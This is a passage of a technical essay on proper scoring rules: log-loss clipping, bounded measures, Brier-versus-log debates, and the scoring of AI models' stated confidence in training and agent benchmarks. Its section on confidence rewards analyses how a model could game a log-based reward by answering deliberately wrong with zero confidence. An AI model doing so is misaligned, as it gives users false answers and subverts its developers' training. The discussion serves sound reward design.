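so the ceiling is simply the price of a zero, and whoever sets it decides the contest.

| Smallest credence scored | Ceiling | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.120 | 0.223 |
| one in a million | 13.8 | 0.189 | 0.223 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 34.5 | 0.396 | 0.223 |

System A wins if the evaluator clips probabilities at one in a million and loses if she clips at 10⁻¹⁵. The two systems tie at about one in 30 million, and she can't tell from the answers which side of that figure to choose. On the Brier score, with no cap, system A wins by 0.012 to 0.040.

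Many evaluators never choose a clipping threshold because their software sets one. According to the documentation for scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.log_loss*, the function clipped at 10⁻¹⁵ until version 1.2, when it switched to the machine precision of the numbers supplied, which is the gap between 1 and the next larger number their format can store. The developers then began to phase out the option of setting another value. The current documentation still specifies machine precision and no longer lists the option. The R package mlr3measures uses 10⁻¹⁵ but lets users change it (mlr-org, 2024).

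Machine precision depends on how many bits a computer uses for each number. In the common 64-bit format it is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which gives a ceiling of 36.0 nats. In the 32-bit format it is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which gives a ceiling of 15.9 nats. System A's average loss is therefore 0.411 in the 64-bit format and 0.210 in the 32-bit format. Storing the credences in 32 bits instead of 64 moves system A from behind system B to ahead of it, although neither system's answers change.

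Such settings can also affect real comparisons. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) tests a method for turning large collections of decision trees into short lists of readable if-then rules, each with a probability. An earlier method, RuleCOSI+, used raw frequencies from its training data, so a rule that covered five cases, all of the same kind, predicted that kind with certainty. The new method smooths these frequencies. Obregon applied both methods to 23 datasets, with a floor at 10⁻¹⁵. For rules from random forests, a common type of tree collection, the average log loss fell from 1.90 with RuleCOSI+ to 0.44 with the new method. The Brier score fell only from 0.228 to 0.210, which was not a statistically significant difference.

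Smoothing probably helped, since the new method had the lower log loss on 21 of the 23 datasets, but the size of the improvement may depend heavily on the floor. Each wrong zero incurs a penalty of 34.5 nats, so wrong zeros in about 4% of cases would be enough to account for the whole gap of 1.46 nats. With a floor of one in a million, the same zeros would have produced a gap of 0.58 nats. Obregon reports the Brier score alongside the log loss partly because the Brier score doesn't depend on the floor.

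### Choosing a cap by the decisions at stake

A cap is easier to defend if it comes from the decisions that listeners face. As the previous section showed, the log score is what we get by giving a decision with threshold c a weight of 1/[c(1 − c)]. Suppose an evaluator thinks that nobody who hears a message will ever act on a chance smaller than ε, and gives such decisions no weight. A low threshold for a claim is a high threshold for its denial, so she should also ignore thresholds above 1 − ε. If the claim is true and the listener's credence q lies between ε and 1 − ε, the loss becomes

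∫ (1/c) dc, from c = q to c = 1 − ε

= −ln q + ln(1 − ε)

For a credence below ε, the integral starts at ε, and for a credence above 1 − ε, the loss is zero. The result is the clipped log score minus a constant, which is the same whether the claim is true or false. Clipping at both ends is therefore equivalent to ignoring decisions with extreme thresholds. The clipped score is proper because every rule built from decisions in this way is proper.

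A penalty with a floor at ε doesn't correspond to any set of decisions. If the claim is true, the penalty stops growing once the listener's credence falls below ε, as if no decisions depended on credences that low. But if the claim is false, lowering her credence further still reduces the penalty, which implies that some decisions do depend on them.

An evaluator who wants to avoid ties among extreme credences can reduce the weights there instead of removing them. For example, rather than clipping at 0.001, she could keep the weight below that point constant at its 0.001 value, and do the same above 0.999. This raises the maximum penalty by one nat, to 7.9, and makes the rule strictly proper.

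The choice of ε also determines whether message A (from 0.5 to 0.01) or message B (from 0.01 to 0.0001) is worse. Clipping at 0.001 leaves A's penalty at 3.91 nats but cuts B's from 4.61 to 2.30, which makes A worse. They tie when ε is 0.0002, so an evaluator who ranks B as worse has to think that decisions with thresholds below one in 5,000 are worth counting.

If ε is set above a threshold that somebody faces, clipping can hide a harmful change in belief. The listener with the deadly mushroom, for example, throws it away if her credence that it is poisonous is above one in a million. A message lowers that credence from 0.0005 to one in ten million, so she eats it. The message's misleadingness is 6.2 nats with clipping at one in a million, but zero with clipping at 0.001, because both credences then count as 0.001.

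## Bounded measures and what they miss

Some measures of error have a maximum built into their formulas, so an evaluator can avoid infinite losses without choosing a cap. The Brier score is the best known. These measures differ in what they reward, and some reward exaggeration.

The spherical score divides the credence in the true state t by the length of the whole list of credences, treated as a vector:

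spherical loss = 1 − qₜ / √(Σ qⱼ²)

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. If one distribution assigns probability 1 to the truth and the other is a person's credences, the distance is 1 − q, the total credence the person gives to falsehoods.

Jensen-Shannon divergence is built from KL divergence. It compares each of two distributions, P and Q, with their average, M:

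J(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

M is the average of P and Q, so neither P nor Q can assign any state more than twice the probability that M does. The logarithms therefore never exceed ln 2, and neither does J. If P assigns probability 1 to the true state, M assigns that state probability (1 + q)/2, which leads to the formula in the table.

The table also includes two members of a family called power scores. All the figures are for a single claim that is true.

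| Measure | Loss at credence q | Maximum | q = 0.5 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − q)² | 1 | 0.250 | 0.980 | 0.9998 |
| Spherical | 1 − q/√[q² + (1 − q)²] | 1 | 0.293 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |
| Total variation | 1 − q | 1 | 0.500 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ln 2 + ½[q ln q − (1 + q) ln(1 + q)] | 0.693 | 0.216 | 0.665 | 0.6926 |
| Power, exponent 1.1 | 10 − 11q^0.1 + q^1.1 + (1 − q)^1.1 | 11 | 0.670 | 4.05 | 6.62 |
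| Power, exponent 1.01 | 100 − 101q^0.01 + q^1.01 + (1 − q)^1.01 | 101 | 0.691 | 4.55 | 8.89 |
| Log | −ln q | none | 0.693 | 4.61 | 9.21 |

The first four measures hardly distinguish one chance in 100 from one in 10,000. The two values differ by about 4% of the maximum for Jensen-Shannon divergence and 2% or less for the others. This is a serious shortcoming when a decision depends on the difference, as it does for the listener who would throw away a mushroom at one chance in 1,000 of poison. The power scores distinguish the two credences much better, although they also have a maximum.

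### Setting the maximum with an exponent

Joyce (2009), in *Accuracy and Coherence*, includes the power scores, which Selten also studied, in a list of common rules. With a suitable scale, the loss for an exponent a greater than 1 is

[1 − a qₜ^(a−1) + (a − 1) Σ qⱼ^a] / (a − 1)

All of these scores are strictly proper. When a is 2, the formula becomes 1 − 2qₜ + Σqⱼ², which is the Brier score summed over all the states. For a single claim, this is twice the figure in the table because it counts both the claim and its denial. As a approaches 1, the sum of the qⱼ^a approaches 1 and the rest of the formula approaches −1 − ln qₜ, so the total approaches the log score.

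Someone who is certain of a falsehood has qₜ = 0 and Σqⱼ^a = 1, so her loss is

(1 + a − 1) / (a − 1) = a / (a − 1)

The maximum penalty is 2 for an exponent of 2, 11 for 1.1 and 101 for 1.01. An evaluator can therefore set the maximum at any value above 1 and still have a strictly proper score, as she can with the beta family. Propriety does not determine which value she should choose.

Her choice affects how she ranks message A, which lowered credence in a truth from 0.5 to 0.01, and message B, which lowered it from 0.01 to 0.0001. With an exponent of 1.1, A's penalty is 3.39 and B's is 2.57, so A is worse. With an exponent of 1.01, the penalties are 3.85 and 4.34, so B is worse, as it is under the log score. The two messages tie at an exponent of about 1.037, where the maximum is 28.

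However high a bounded measure's maximum, the penalty it adds for each further hundredfold fall in credence must eventually shrink. With an exponent of 1.1, each such fall at very low credences adds about 63% as much penalty as the one before, whereas the log score adds the same penalty each time.

### Distances that reward exaggeration

Total variation, which here is the plain distance between credence and truth, rewards exaggeration. So do Hellinger distance, its square, and Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and wants to minimize her expected distance from the truth.

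| Measure | Best credence to hold | Expected loss at 0.7 | Expected loss at the best credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | 0.420 | 0.300 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.845 | 0.250 | 0.238 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.817 | 0.185 | 0.179 |
| Brier | 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Log | 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.611 |

Joyce shows that the plain distance between credence and truth can go badly wrong as a measure of accuracy. Suppose you are about to roll a fair die and give each face a credence of 1/6. Somebody else gives every face a credence of zero, which is inconsistent because the die must land on one of them. Whichever face comes up, your average distance from the truth over the six claims is 0.278, and hers is only 0.167.

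More data can reduce the problem. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (2013) examines Hellinger distance for comparing a model's probabilities with observed frequencies. If an event has a true probability of 0.25, a model that gives it 0.10 scores better on average than a perfect model when there are 1, 2, 5, 6 or 10 observations. The right probabilities reliably score best only as the number of observations grows without limit. A message about a settled fact can be compared with only one truth, which is the worst case.

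The distortion in squared Hellinger distance follows a simple pattern. A person minimizes the expected distance by squaring each of her credences and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which is how 0.7 becomes 0.845. If the evaluator does this for her before measuring the distance, she has no further reason to exaggerate, and the loss becomes

1 − √(qₜ² / Σqⱼ²) = 1 − qₜ / √(Σqⱼ²)

which is the spherical score.

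If we judge a speaker with a credence of 0.7 by his listener's Jensen-Shannon divergence from the truth, he does best on average to leave her with a credence of 0.817. An evaluator who uses this measure or the Hellinger distance after the facts are known therefore encourages speakers to overstate their case. As with the Hellinger distance in the model of the urn experiments, the problem disappears if we measure the listener's distance from the speaker's own credences instead of from the truth.

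The two aims agree under both KL divergence and the squared distance behind the Brier score, so this advantage is no reason to prefer the log score to the Brier score, or the reverse.

### When ruling out a falsehood raises the loss

The main objection to the Brier score, which Fallis and Lewis raised in 2016, is that learning that a falsehood is false can make a person's score worse. In the earlier example, a street performer has hidden a ball under one of three cups. The ball is under the first, but from watching earlier rounds you think that cup unlikely, and your credences are 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. You lift the third cup and find nothing. Your credences in the other two keep their ratio, so they become 1/4 and 3/4.

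before: (6/7)² + (3/7)² + (3/7)² = 54/49 = 1.102

after: (3/4)² + (3/4)² + 0² = 18/16 = 1.125

You have eliminated a falsehood and your credence in the truth has nearly doubled. Your log loss has fallen from 1.95 to 1.39, but your Brier loss has risen. When two falsehoods share the remaining credence equally, ruling one out raises the Brier loss if the credence in the truth was below about 0.155.

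Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, extend the example to any number of false hypotheses, each of which starts with three times the credence of the true one. Suppose a detective has ten innocent suspects and clears them one at a time. With n of them left, her Brier loss is

9n(n + 1) / (3n + 1)²

The investigator's Brier score rises from 1.03 with ten innocent suspects left to 1.125 with one, then drops to zero when she clears the last. By this measure she makes no progress until the end of the investigation, although her log loss falls at every step.

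This means that an evaluator of messages can count a true and relevant report as misleading. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, give the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, who showed in the 1840s that deaths from childbed fever fell when doctors washed their hands. His results counted against the accepted theory that bad air caused the disease, but he wrongly blamed particles from corpses instead of microbes. They suppose that a typical doctor gave microbes a credence of 0.01, corpse particles 0.19 and bad air 0.8. If that doctor had accepted the results, his credences would have become 0.05, 0.95 and 0. His Brier loss would have risen from 1.66 to 1.81, so by the Brier score, the report would have misled him.

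A defender of the Brier score can reply that evidence sometimes misleads people through bad luck. Because the score is proper, the doctor would have expected the results to make him more accurate, even though they didn't. Lewis and colleagues accept the mathematics but find it absurd to call such episodes mishaps. In their view, if much of the history of science counts as a mishap under a measure, that measure can't be measuring what we mean by getting closer to the truth.

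A better reply is that concentrating belief in one falsehood can lead people to act on it, as the example of the searcher who walked south suggests. When you lifted the third cup, you went from having no favourite to being 75% sure of the wrong cup. Unlike the log score, the Brier score accounts for this harm.

Lewis and colleagues answer that the problem also arises when no falsehood becomes very probable, but one of their two examples doesn't work. In it, a scientist in 1999 gives credences of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.05 to three theories of autism, the last of which blames a vaccine. They calculate that ruling out the vaccine raises her Brier loss from 0.555 to 0.562, but only because they round her new credences to 0.47 and 0.53. Without rounding, her loss falls to 0.554. Their other example, with eleven hypotheses, works, but the loss rises by only 0.00002. Large increases in loss do seem to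 require a large rise in confidence in some falsehood.

Dunn (2019), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, responds that some false hypotheses are closer to the truth than others. Semmelweis was wrong about the particles but right that doctors carried the disease on their hands. If we score only whether hands carry the disease and whether microbes cause it, counting each claim and its denial, the typical doctor's Brier loss falls from 3.26 to 1.96. Lewis and colleagues say that this doesn't always help. In 1850 Foucault's measurements of the speed of light supported Huygens's wave theory over Newton's particle theory, but the truth combines features of both, so neither theory was clearly closer to it. Even with the weights that suit the Semmelweis case, the loss rises from 1.31 to 1.90.

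The objection counts against the Brier score specifically, and not against having a maximum. The spherical loss depends only on how large each false credence is relative to the true one:

1 − 1 / √[1 + Σ (qⱼ/qₜ)²]

where the sum covers the false states. Eliminating a falsehood removes a term and leaves the other ratios unchanged, so the loss always falls. In the example with the cups it goes from 0.77 to 0.68. A power score can also come close to passing. With an exponent of 1.1 and two equally likely falsehoods, the loss rises only if the credence in the truth was below about two in 100 billion.

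The log score also has this problem if an evaluator scores each possibility as a separate claim and adds the results. Suppose a listener has credences of 0.04, 0.48 and 0.48 in three states, and the first is true. Ruling out the third raises the total penalty from 4.53 to 5.13 nats, because the listener is now nearly certain of the second, which is false. Philosophers use such totals to prove that credences should obey the laws of probability, and Lewis and Fallis argue that none of the standard scores can both support that proof and avoid the objection. Someone judging messages can assume that the reference listener's credences obey those laws, so she doesn't need the proof and can use the ordinary log score, which depends only on the credence in the true possibility.

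### The case for the Brier score

Joyce defends the Brier score as a measure of pure accuracy, which he separates from how informative or practically important a belief is. Part of his case is that squaring the distance between credence and truth gives a proper score, meaning that someone expects to do best by keeping the credence she has, while raising the distance to any other power does not. With cubes, someone with a credence of 0.7 would expect to do best by lowering it to 0.604, and with an exponent of 1.5, by raising it to 0.845.

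He also cites a theorem by Savage about measures of how far credences are from other probabilities as well as from truth values. Suppose such a measure is strictly proper, adds up over claims, depends only on the size of the difference between each credence and its target, and penalizes a small step away from the truth more than it rewards an equal step towards it. Then it must be the Brier score, perhaps with different weights for different claims.

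The theorem is correct, but its assumption about differences is the point in dispute. The log score depends on ratios, and its defenders think a fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 is a large change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this criticism of a similar argument by D'Agostino and Sinigaglia, and notes that replacing differences with ratios throughout their argument would allow the log score.

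Another of Joyce's reasons is that the Brier score combines two virtues. Suppose a person gives ten claims a credence of 0.8 and six turn out true. Her average Brier loss is 0.28, which splits into

(0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.04 + 0.24

The first term measures calibration, or how well her credence matches the share of claims that are true. The second measures how poorly she separated truths from falsehoods, and would be zero if she had given all the true claims one credence and all the false ones another. The log score can also be split this way. Her average log loss is 0.778, of which 0.105 is the KL divergence between the share of true claims and her credence, and 0.673 is the remaining uncertainty. Levinstein, in *Accuracy Uncomposed*, also objects to building calibration into the definition of accuracy, since he thinks that people who value accuracy above all should explain why calibration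 matters instead of assuming it. A single message about one fact is also too little to show whether a listener is well calibrated.

Pettigrew's argument concerns the proof that credences should obey the laws of probability. His example is Phil, who has a credence of 0.9 in a claim and 0.2 in its denial. On the Brier score, credences of 0.85 and 0.15 are more accurate than Phil's whether or not the claim is true. Some other pairs beat Phil's in the same way on the log score, and some do on the spherical score, but no single pair does so on both. Pettigrew (2018), in *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, concludes that the proof fails if several scores are legitimate, because Phil may not know which is right. He therefore adds the symmetry axiom, which only the Brier score satisfies.

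This is a reason to want a single score, but we then need the symmetry axiom to select it, despite the difficulties described earlier. Pettigrew himself later worked with Williams on conditions that admit every continuous, strictly proper score that adds up over claims. Besides, a listener whose credences already add up to 1 doesn't have Phil's problem.

Joyce has a more useful argument against the spherical score, the obvious alternative for someone who wants a maximum penalty but is troubled by the cups. A person knows that an urn holds nine white balls and one black, and gives black a credence of 0.1. Somebody draws the black ball without showing her, and we can give her a pill that raises or lowers her credence by 0.01 at random. On the spherical score, the pill slightly reduces her average loss, because the gain from moving up is larger than the loss from moving down. Meaningless rumours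 that nudged her credence up and down would have the same effect. On the Brier and log scores, the pill slightly increases her average loss. Joyce treats the principle behind this example as optional, but McCutcheon agrees that a good score should count the pill as harmful.

### Honest evidence that lowers a bounded score

Every smooth proper score with a maximum penalty also has a consequence for messages, even when only one claim is at issue. Suppose the bridge is gone, and the hiker has a credence of 0.9 that it is. A friend who knows it is gone could let her ask a passer-by who, she knows, gives the right answer 80% of the time. The friend therefore knows there is an 80% chance that he will say the bridge is gone, raising her credence to 0.973, and a 20% chance that he will say it is standing, lowering her credence to 0.692.

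| Score | Hiker's loss now | Friend's expectation if she asks |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| Brier | 0.010 | 0.020 |

Under the Brier score, the friend should keep the hiker away from the passer-by, even though she would expect his answer to lower her loss from 0.090 to 0.075. Pruss (2026) calls this kind of interference "pure-risk-based paternalism" and states that it is sometimes recommended under the Brier and spherical scores, but never under the log score.

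The formula for misleadingness explains why the log score avoids it. A message m has a misleadingness of ln [P(m) / P(m | t)], where t is the truth. If the listener is right about how reliable her source is, each message has a probability of P(m | t), and the average is

Σ P(m | t) ln [P(m) / P(m | t)]

which is a KL divergence with a minus sign, so it can't be positive. On the log score, a source whose reliability the listener judges correctly never misleads her on average, whatever the truth turns out to be.

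Pruss also gives the condition that a smooth proper score must meet to have this property. In terms of the weight w(c) on decisions with threshold c, the slope of ln w(c) must lie between

(3c − 2) / [c(1 − c)] and (3c − 1) / [c(1 − c)]

The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, so the weight's slope is zero, and the score fails the condition whenever c is below 1/3 or above 2/3. The upper limit is close to −1/c when c is near zero, so the weight must grow at least as fast as 1/c as the threshold approaches zero. As we have seen, this makes the total weight infinite and the penalty unlimited, so no score with a maximum penalty can meet Pruss's condition. A power score with an exponent of 1.01 also fails it, though only at extreme credences or by small amounts.

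Someone who is nearly sure of a truth has little to gain from more evidence and a lot to lose if it misleads her. For the evidence to be worthwhile on average, the score must give her noticeable credit for becoming surer still. A proper score ties that credit to the penalty for being nearly sure of a falsehood, so the penalty has to grow without limit.

This is a better argument for an unlimited penalty than the one from betting, because it doesn't require anyone to bet everything they have. But it is persuasive only if we agree that the friend should never interfere, which depends on what the hiker will do. If she turns back whenever her credence that the bridge is gone exceeds 0.8, she is safe now, and asking the passer-by gives her a 20% chance of walking on to the river. A friend who cares about her safety has good reason to steer her away from him. On the log score, the benefit she would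 get in decisions that require more than 90% confidence outweighs that risk, even if she never faces such a decision.

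## Scoring the confidence that AI models state

A language model that answers a question can also state its credence that the answer is right. Developers can score that credence as they would a human forecaster's, which penalizes the model for its own overconfidence rather than a listener's. But a model that answers freely chooses the claim it is scored on, which forecasters usually don't. It can therefore keep its loss low by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a credence of zero.

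### Rewarding right answers and honest credences

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and a training program makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Developers who train models to reason often give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, object that this reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and the same for a mistake as for an abstention, so guessing always pays. Their alternative has the model state a credence q with its answer, and subtracts the Brier loss. These are rewards, so higher is better:

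reward if right: 1 − (1 − q)²

reward if wrong: −q²

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. The Brier score is proper, so the model does best to state q = p, and it then expects

p × [1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p) × p² = p²

This rises with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

With the log score instead, the reward is 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An honest model now expects p − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy, the log loss that someone with credence p expects from her own credence:

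H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward, Brier | Expected reward, log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the log reward, an answer that is certain to be wrong gets 0 if the model states zero confidence in it, while an honest answer with an even chance of being right gets −0.19 on average. An honest answer has a positive expected reward only if its chance of being right is above about 0.65. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and assigns equal probability to Sydney and Canberra, it would get a higher reward on average by answering "Paris" with zero confidence.

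A larger reward for right answers reduces the problem. Let that reward be λ, and let T(q) and F(q) be the losses for stating q when the answer is right and when it is wrong. An honest model expects

λp − p T(p) − (1 − p) F(p)

For a proper rule, the terms containing the slopes of T and F cancel, so this expectation rises with p at the rate

λ − [T(p) − F(p)]

A better answer therefore never lowers the expected reward if T(p) − F(p) is at most λ for every p. Damani and colleagues state this condition correctly in their appendix, although λ is missing from the last line of their proof. For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For the log score, it is ln[(1 − p)/p], which exceeds any fixed λ when p is small enough.

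No finite reward for right answers removes the flaw in the log version, but a moderate one makes it very small. If a right answer earns 5 instead of 1, a deliberate error scores higher than an honest attempt only when the attempt has less than a 1.8% chance of being right. At a reward of 10, the threshold is about 0.012%. But with a larger reward for right answers, stating an accurate credence makes up a smaller part of the total reward.

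Capping the loss does not solve the problem by itself, either. If a right answer adds only 0.5 under the Brier version, an honest model's expected score is p² − p/2, where p is its chance of being right. Below one half, that score is negative, so a surely wrong answer given with zero confidence, which scores zero, does better. With a log loss clipped at a probability of 0.001, the reward for a right answer must be at least 6.9 to prevent this. With no reward for being right, as in two earlier training methods that Damani and colleagues criticize, a surely wrong answer given with zero confidence scores as well as a surely right one given with full confidence.

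### What the training achieved

They tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of those paragraphs so the model sometimes lacked the evidence it needed. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged, across the groups, the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers.

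On HotpotQA, rewarding only correct answers produced 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while the combined reward produced 62.1% and 0.03. On six other datasets, calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training with the correctness reward and 0.21 after training with the combined reward. The combined reward thus produced much worse calibration on new subjects than on HotpotQA. The main experiments don't include a model trained on the log version, so the prediction that such a model would make deliberate errors remains untested.

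The same paper does compare the two losses in a setting where deliberate errors are impossible. A second model, a classifier, estimated the chance that each answer the first model had already given was right. On HotpotQA, the classifiers trained with the log loss and the Brier loss both had a Brier loss of 0.22. On the other datasets, the log version did better after training on HotpotQA (0.27 against 0.32), and the Brier version did better after training on mathematics (0.28 against 0.34). The unlimited penalty had no consistent advantage or disadvantage.

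Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, also leave the answer alone and train only the stated confidence, which is a whole number from 0 to 100. Before choosing a number, the model gives each of them a probability. If rᵢ is its probability of saying i, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

Σ rᵢ (y − i/100)²

The model minimizes its expected loss by choosing the number closest to its real chance of being right. This training cut Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error from 0.48 to 0.04 on HotpotQA, and from 0.28 to 0.11 on average over five datasets. A Qwen model's average error fell only from 0.38 to 0.29.

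Replacing the squares in this formula with a log loss would require a cap on the loss. A language model gives every number at least a tiny probability, including 0 and 100. One of those two is always a fully confident prediction of the wrong outcome, so the loss would be infinite for every question, even when the model's most likely reply is sensible.

### How a training method can undo a proper score

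Models that forecast world events usually spread their probability over a fixed list of outcomes, so they can't improve their score by choosing an answer that is almost certainly wrong. This makes the log score's other properties matter more. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model searched old news at several dates before each event was settled, made a forecast each time, and received a reward based on the Brier score. On later events, its average Brier loss, summed over the outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626.

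The training method they used has the model make several forecasts for the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward. The standard version also divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards. Ye and colleagues prove that this division can make a proper score reward the wrong probabilities.

For example, suppose an event has a 0.9 chance of happening and the model's forecasts vary slightly around 0.9. A small change in the forecast affects the log loss nine times as much if the event fails to happen as if it happens, since the slopes are 1/0.1 and 1/0.9. This difference makes 0.9 the best forecast because it exactly offsets the nine-to-one odds. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference, so training behaves as if the odds were 81 to 1 and pushes the forecast up towards 0.988. That target rises as the forecast rises, so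 training keeps pushing the forecast towards certainty.

Any smooth proper rule gives the same result. At 0.9, the Brier loss has slopes of 0.2 and 1.8, which also differ by a factor of nine. An unlimited penalty for certainty therefore does not protect against this error.

Experiments by Ye and colleagues support this. They trained models on Brier rewards and on log rewards, with and without the division. Under both rewards, the division made the models overconfident and worsened their Brier and log scores, but barely changed how often the outcome they rated most likely was correct. Damani and colleagues also left the division out.

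### When a forecaster's rank depends on the rule

The same paper compares twelve forecasters, including a baseline that gives every outcome the same probability, on 797 forecasts about 230 events. It reports each forecaster's log loss relative to the market's, which doesn't affect their ranking.

| Forecaster | Brier loss | Rank | Log loss above the market's | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 1 | 0.364 | 1 |
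| Qwen3.5 | 0.653 | 4 | 0.482 | 6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air with BLF, a forecasting program | 0.671 | 8 | 0.458 | 4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.719 | 9 | 0.738 | 11 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.771 | 12 | 0.727 | 10 |

The outcome MiniMax rated most likely occurred 46% of the time, twice the baseline's rate. MiniMax clearly beat the baseline on the Brier score but did slightly worse on the log score. The log score difference of 0.011 is far smaller than the statistical uncertainty, so it is fair to conclude that overconfidence cancelled out most of the information in MiniMax's forecasts, as measured by that score. Someone who acts on whichever outcome a forecast rates most likely would still much prefer MiniMax to the baseline.

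A few forecasts could change such a ranking. The version of Ye and colleagues' model that keeps notes between dates leads Qwen3.5 by 0.069 on the log score and 0.023 on the Brier score. If it gave the true answer a one-in-a-million chance on a yes-or-no question where an even chance would have been reasonable, its average log loss would rise by 0.016 and its average Brier loss by 0.002. Five such forecasts would put it behind Qwen3.5 on the log score, or nine if probabilities had a floor of 0.001. On the Brier score, it would take about thirteen.

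In a smaller test, one forecast can be enough to change which model scores better. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) scores forecasts of past events by accuracy, Brier score and log score. It excludes questions that opened before a model's training data ended, because the model may remember the answer instead of predicting it. This precaution is sensible, since GPT-5.4 without search tools was right on 69.2% of the questions before the exclusion and 52.7% after it. But the exclusion left that model only 55 of 120 questions. One forecast like the one described above would raise its average log loss by 0.24, more than three times the gap between Qwen3.5 and its rival.

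### Agents that are almost always sure

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, tend to be very confident. Raghu and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B, an open model, state at every step its probability of eventually completing the task. They scored each probability and averaged the scores, giving more weight to the early steps, when a warning is most useful. In Tau2-Bench, a test of customer service tasks, the agent completed the task in 44% of 201 runs, but most of the probabilities it stated were near 0.90, 0.95 or 1.

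They scored the credences with the log score, the Brier score and Beta(2,4), the member of the beta family with α = 2 and β = 4. For the log score, they clipped credences at one in a million. The next table gives the loss for a single step of a run that fails.

| Stated credence in success | Log loss | Brier loss | Beta(2,4), share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.81 | 99.87% |
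| 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 99.99% |
| 1 (clipped to 0.999999) | 13.8 | 1.00 | 100% |

Beta(2,4) gives the most weight to decisions with thresholds near 0.25 and almost none to those above 0.9, so it hardly distinguishes an agent that is 90% sure from one that is certain. For a very confident agent, it does little more than count failures. The log score penalizes a failure at a stated confidence of 1 more than four times as heavily as one at 0.95, but that ratio depends on where the probabilities are clipped.

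The agent's average log loss on Tau2-Bench was 6.35, compared with 0.69 for a constant forecast equal to the success rate. To average that much, the agent must have been completely sure at roughly three quarters of the weighted steps in failed runs, if its credences at the other steps in those runs were 0.90 or 0.95. With the same credences, clipping at 0.001 would have given an average loss of about 3.3, and clipping at 10⁻¹⁵ about 15.

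Raghu and colleagues also recalibrated the credences, using half of the runs to adjust the other half. A stated 0.90 became 0.33 and a stated 1 became 0.47. The log loss fell to 0.68, barely better than the constant forecast. The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well confidence separates successes from failures, went from 0.62 to 0.61. They rightly conclude that this measure misses a very large error in the probabilities. However, the Brier score fell from 0.54 to 0.24, so it detects the same error without an unlimited penalty.

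The study covers only one model, so it can't show whether the choice of rule changes a ranking of models. But the choice does change the ranking of five ways to measure that model's confidence. The measures use either the credence the model stated or the probabilities it gave to its own words, taken over its whole output at each step or only over the action it chose. These are the average losses on HotpotQA.

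| Measure of confidence | Log | Brier | Beta(2,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated credence | 2.64 | 0.356 | 0.00689 |
| Entropy, whole output | 1.05 | 0.345 | 0.00693 |
| Word probability, whole output | 1.20 | 0.367 | 0.00694 |
| Entropy, action only | 2.14 | 0.388 | 0.00694 |
| Word probability, action only | 2.52 | 0.398 | 0.00695 |
| Constant forecast | 0.68 | 0.243 | 0.00649 |

The stated credence is the worst of the five measures on the log score, second best on the Brier score and best on Beta(2,4). On Tau2-Bench, the log and Brier scores produce the same order. The lead on Beta(2,4) is less than 1%, which is too small to justify choosing a measure. All five measures do worse than the constant forecast under all three rules.

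### Mistakes in the answer key

When a run reaches the maximum number of steps, evaluators may not know whether the agent would have succeeded. One simple approach is to count the run as a failure. Raghu and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA by restarting stopped runs and letting each continue up to ten times. Of the 87 runs they kept, about two thirds never succeeded, but the average chance of success was 24%. Counting them all as failures gave the agent's stated credences a log loss of 1.93. Using the estimated chances of success instead reduced it to 1.29.

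The log score magnifies grading errors because a confident, correct model gets the full penalty when the evaluator marks it wrong. Suppose a model is always right, but the answer key is wrong on one question in a hundred. If the model always states 0.999999, its average log loss is 0.138. If it states 0.99, the average falls to 0.056, although the model now doubts answers it has no reason to doubt. The corresponding Brier scores are 0.0100 and 0.0099. To distinguish between very high credences, an evaluator therefore needs an answer key with an error rate well below the doubts she wants to measure.

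### Estimating the loss from yes-or-no answers

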